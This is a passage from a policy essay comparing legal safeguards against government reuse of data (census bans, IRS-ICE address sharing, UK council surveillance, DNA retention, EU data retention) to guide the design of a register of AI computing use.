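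The ban on disclosing census answers has held much better since its wartime exception ended in 1947. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that the ban did not cover the copies companies kept of their census forms, and Congress protected those copies the next year. In 1980 FBI agents arrived at a census office in Colorado Springs with a search warrant, and an employee held them off until senior officials found a solution that kept the answers confidential. In 2010 the Justice Department told Congress that the PATRIOT Act had not overridden the ban.

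Both weaknesses could affect an AI register. A statute might protect the regulator's copy of a report but leave the company's copy open to a subpoena. Statistics on computing use by district or nationality could also point officials towards a small group without naming anyone.

### Tax addresses and immigration enforcement

Congress wrote the modern rule on tax secrecy, Section 6103 of the tax code, in 1976, after the Watergate scandal revealed that the White House had used tax information against its enemies. The rule bars the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from sharing tax information with other agencies except under listed conditions. One exception lets criminal investigators obtain a taxpayer's address, but they must first supply the person's name and address, so the IRS can help only with people they have already identified.

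In April 2025 the treasury and homeland security secretaries agreed that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would share taxpayers' addresses with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The acting head of the IRS resigned in protest. That summer ICE requested the addresses of 1.28 million people, and the IRS supplied more than 47,000, according to Bramwell (2026), in *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*.

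The IRS checked ICE's requests for addresses with a computer program that accepted anything with a five- or nine-digit number in the address field. Thomson Reuters' *Members of Congress Tell Court IRS Unlawfully Gave ICE Bulk Addresses* reports Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly's observation that ICE could have entered "Don't Care 12345" and still received a real address. She blocked the sharing procedure in November 2025.

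In February 2026 the IRS admitted that it had given ICE addresses in response to incomplete requests. Bloomberg Government's *IRS Defends ICE Data Sharing on Appeal, Despite Disclosure Error* reports that the IRS put these errors at under 5 per cent of the people it had matched. Judge Kollar-Kotelly counted about 42,695 violations, or roughly 90 per cent. The figures probably differ because the IRS and the judge had different standards for what counted as an address.

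Two appeal rulings have since clarified what the law allows. In February 2026, in a case brought by immigrant groups, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington refused to halt the agreement. It held that the IRS may disclose addresses when it receives a complete request, as the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* explains. In September another panel kept Kollar-Kotelly's block in place because the automated procedure did not check whether requests were complete. The rulings are compatible, and under both, ICE could still obtain addresses lawfully by meeting the conditions for each person.

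The statute stopped the bulk transfer only after tens of thousands of disclosures. FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* quotes the September panel as saying that unlawful disclosures would probably be "difficult or impossible to remedy". Demand for the data was about as strong as it could be, since the president had made deportation a priority and two cabinet members had signed the agreement.

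The criminal penalties did little to prevent any of this. The Justice Department, which would have to prosecute the officials responsible, was defending the programme in court. Those with a motive to enforce the law were outsiders, including a taxpayers' group, a small-business network and two unions. They could sue because Section 6103 sets definite conditions that a judge could compare with the IRS's procedure.

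A vaguer law is harder for outsiders to enforce in court. In March 2025 the same judge refused to block the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting team, from seeing Treasury data. She wrote that an increased risk of a data breach was not enough for an injunction, according to *The AI State is a Surveillance State* (Salvaggio, 2025). A company challenging the misuse of a chip register would have a much stronger case if the statute listed who could search the register and what each request must contain.

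### British councils and minor offences

Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 set rules for covert surveillance by public bodies. Ministers spoke mostly about terrorism and serious crime, but the government also authorised local councils to use some of the powers. A council's own managers could approve each operation. Councils used the powers against rogue traders and benefit fraud, as well as littering and dog fouling. In 2008 Poole council secretly followed Jenny Paton and her family for about three weeks to check whether they lived in the catchment area of a popular school. A tribunal ruled in 2010 that the surveillance was unlawful.

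That year the campaign group Big Brother Watch reported that 372 councils had carried out 8,575 operations in two years, or nearly 12 a day. The coalition government responded with two restrictions that took effect in November 2012. A magistrate must approve each operation, and the suspected offence must normally carry at least six months in prison, with an exception for selling alcohol or tobacco to children.

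The Chief Surveillance Commissioner's annual reports show that surveillance operations authorised by public bodies outside law enforcement fell from about 9,900 in 2008–09 to 8,500 in 2009–10 and 4,400 in 2013–14. These totals include the benefits department, which accounted for most of the 2013–14 figure, so the fall among councils was probably steeper.

Some of that fall came before the new rules. Newspapers had ridiculed councils for years, the government had tightened the rules in 2010 on who could sign authorisations, and councils were losing staff to budget cuts. The national totals also leave out surveillance done without an authorisation. An authorisation mainly protects a council from legal challenge, and a council can still watch someone suspected of a lesser offence without one, at its own legal risk.

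The crime threshold probably limited councils more than the need for a magistrate's approval did. Dog fouling carries only a fine, so a council can no longer get approval for that kind of operation, even from a sympathetic magistrate. Whoever approves each request hears only the applicant's side. American judges almost never refuse a delayed-notice warrant, and justices of the peace in Western Australia backed most of the police requests for check-in data. Requiring approval can still help when refusals are rare, because officials may not bother to submit weak requests. Stricter internal approval probably also helped reduce the FBI's Section 702 searches.

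Most of the enforcement in Britain came from journalists, campaigners and Paton, who brought the tribunal case herself. Councils had little political power to resist. A national police force or intelligence agency would have fought harder to keep the same powers.

### DNA profiles and *S and Marper*

Until 2001, police in England and Wales had to destroy a suspect's DNA sample and fingerprints if a court acquitted the suspect or prosecutors dropped the case. Parliament repealed that duty, and the police began keeping both indefinitely. They could then use a sample taken to investigate one offence to search for suspects in any later one.

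Two people from Sheffield challenged the police's retention of their data. One, known as S, was 11 when the police arrested him for attempted robbery, and a court acquitted him. The other, Michael Marper, had faced a harassment charge that prosecutors dropped. They lost in every British court, including the House of Lords. In December 2008 the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously in *S and Marper v United Kingdom* that the "blanket and indiscriminate" retention of unconvicted people's data violated their right to private life.

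The ruling did not itself remove any records. The Labour government proposed keeping most unconvicted adults' profiles for six years, and the police kept adding new ones. The Conservatives and Liberal Democrats, who had both promised stricter rules, formed a government in 2010 and passed the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012. By the time its DNA rules took effect in October 2013, officials had removed about 1.77 million DNA profiles and 1.67 million fingerprint records of innocent people. They had also destroyed more than 7.7 million physical samples, including samples from convicted people whose profiles stayed on the database.

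This is the clearest reversal of a secondary use that an agency valued. It took nearly five years after the ruling, and a claimant who has to exhaust the national courts would typically spend another seven and a half years in litigation before the ruling. The court imposed the legal duty, but the police and the outgoing government wanted to keep as much as they could. The election then brought in ministers who wanted to comply.

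The change also did not cover similar data. In 2012 the High Court ruled that London's police were unlawfully keeping photographs of people they had arrested but never convicted. By 2017 the national police database held more than 19 million custody images, and the government decided that most unconvicted people would have to ask for deletion. Few people are likely to ask police to delete a photograph they have forgotten about. An AI law that relies on deletion should make it automatic for every type of record.

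### The Data Retention Directive

After the bombings in Madrid in 2004 and London in 2005, the European Union's Data Retention Directive required phone and internet companies to keep records of everyone's communications for six months to two years. The records covered who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. Police could request them when investigating serious crimes.

Digital Rights Ireland, a small campaign group, sued in 2006. In April 2014 the EU's Court of Justice declared the Data Retention Directive invalid because it covered practically everyone in Europe and set too few limits on access. But the ruling removed only the EU requirement to retain data. Each country had passed its own retention law, which generally remained in force until a national court or parliament removed it.

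Courts in Austria, Romania, Slovenia and several other countries soon struck down their national data retention laws. Britain replaced its law within about three months, with a bill that went through parliament in a week. Two members of parliament, David Davis and Tom Watson, challenged the new law, though Davis later joined the cabinet and withdrew from the case. In December 2016 the Court of Justice ruled that EU law did not allow general and indiscriminate data retention for fighting crime.

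Governments kept trying to require data retention after courts ruled against it. Belgium's constitutional court annulled one retention law in 2015 and its replacement in 2021, and parliament passed a third in 2022. France kept broad retention by relying on an exception for serious threats to national security. Germany's constitutional court annulled the country's first law in 2010 and ordered companies to delete the data immediately. Parliament passed another in 2015, which the courts also blocked. The *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung einer IP-Adressspeicherung* (Bundesrat, 2026), a bill the German government sent to the upper house in May 2026, would make companies store internet addresses.

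The Court of Justice has also relaxed some limits. In 2020 it allowed temporary general retention during a serious threat to national security and gave governments more freedom to have internet addresses stored. In 2024 it let France's anti-piracy authority match stored addresses to names, provided that strict safeguards kept the authority from learning much about people's private lives. Europe adopted retention after terrorist attacks, and two decades later officials could use some retained data to identify people who shared films.

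The litigation narrowed data retention and stopped it for years in some countries, but governments still wanted the data. Ministers could simply draft another bill, while campaigners had to bring each new case themselves.

### Ranking the safeguards

The table ranks the safeguards by how well they worked against people who wanted the data outside emergencies. The confidence ratings apply to each safeguard's position in the ranking.

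| Safeguard | Main test | Effect on misuse | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban that overrides other laws, including powers of seizure | German toll data | Prevented it | Medium; one strong case |
| Deletion of existing records | British DNA profiles | Reversed it, years late | Medium; it needed a change of government |
| Minimum seriousness of the offence | British councils | Probably reduced it | Low; other changes came at the same time |
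| Ban with exceptions that outsiders can enforce in court | US tax addresses | Stopped it after 47,000 disclosures | Medium; litigation continues |
| Annulment of a surveillance law | EU data retention | Interrupted it | Medium; results varied by country |
| Case-by-case approval alone | Magistrates and judges | Rarely refused it | Low; deterrence is invisible |

COVIDSafe adds only a little support for the first two rows, because demand for its data was low. Both COVIDSafe and the toll system have clean records, but the toll law deserves much more weight. Tax secrecy ranks below the crime threshold for British councils' surveillance despite its stronger wording, but it also faced far more determined opponents, including a White House that wanted addresses from tax records. The crime threshold might have held less well under the same pressure.

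Bans can also fail when demand for the data is weak, if the people holding it want to help. In Mainz, police got Luca records despite a clear federal ban because the health office cooperated. The toll operator had nothing to gain from helping detectives, and its contract and reputation depended on refusing. An AI law could create a similar motive to refuse by giving the records to a body that answers to neither the police nor the immigration service, and by letting companies and customers sue over each unlawful disclosure.

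The ranking is limited to ordinary times because of the census. The ban on sharing census records would otherwise belong in the top row, but Congress lifted it less than four months after Pearl Harbor. One case from 1942 isn't enough to tell how often this would happen, but standby monitoring is meant for that kind of emergency. Deletion is the best legal protection in such an emergency, and an AI regulator could delete old entries from its registers every few months. It would still need the current entries to do its job, and a frightened government would ask for those.
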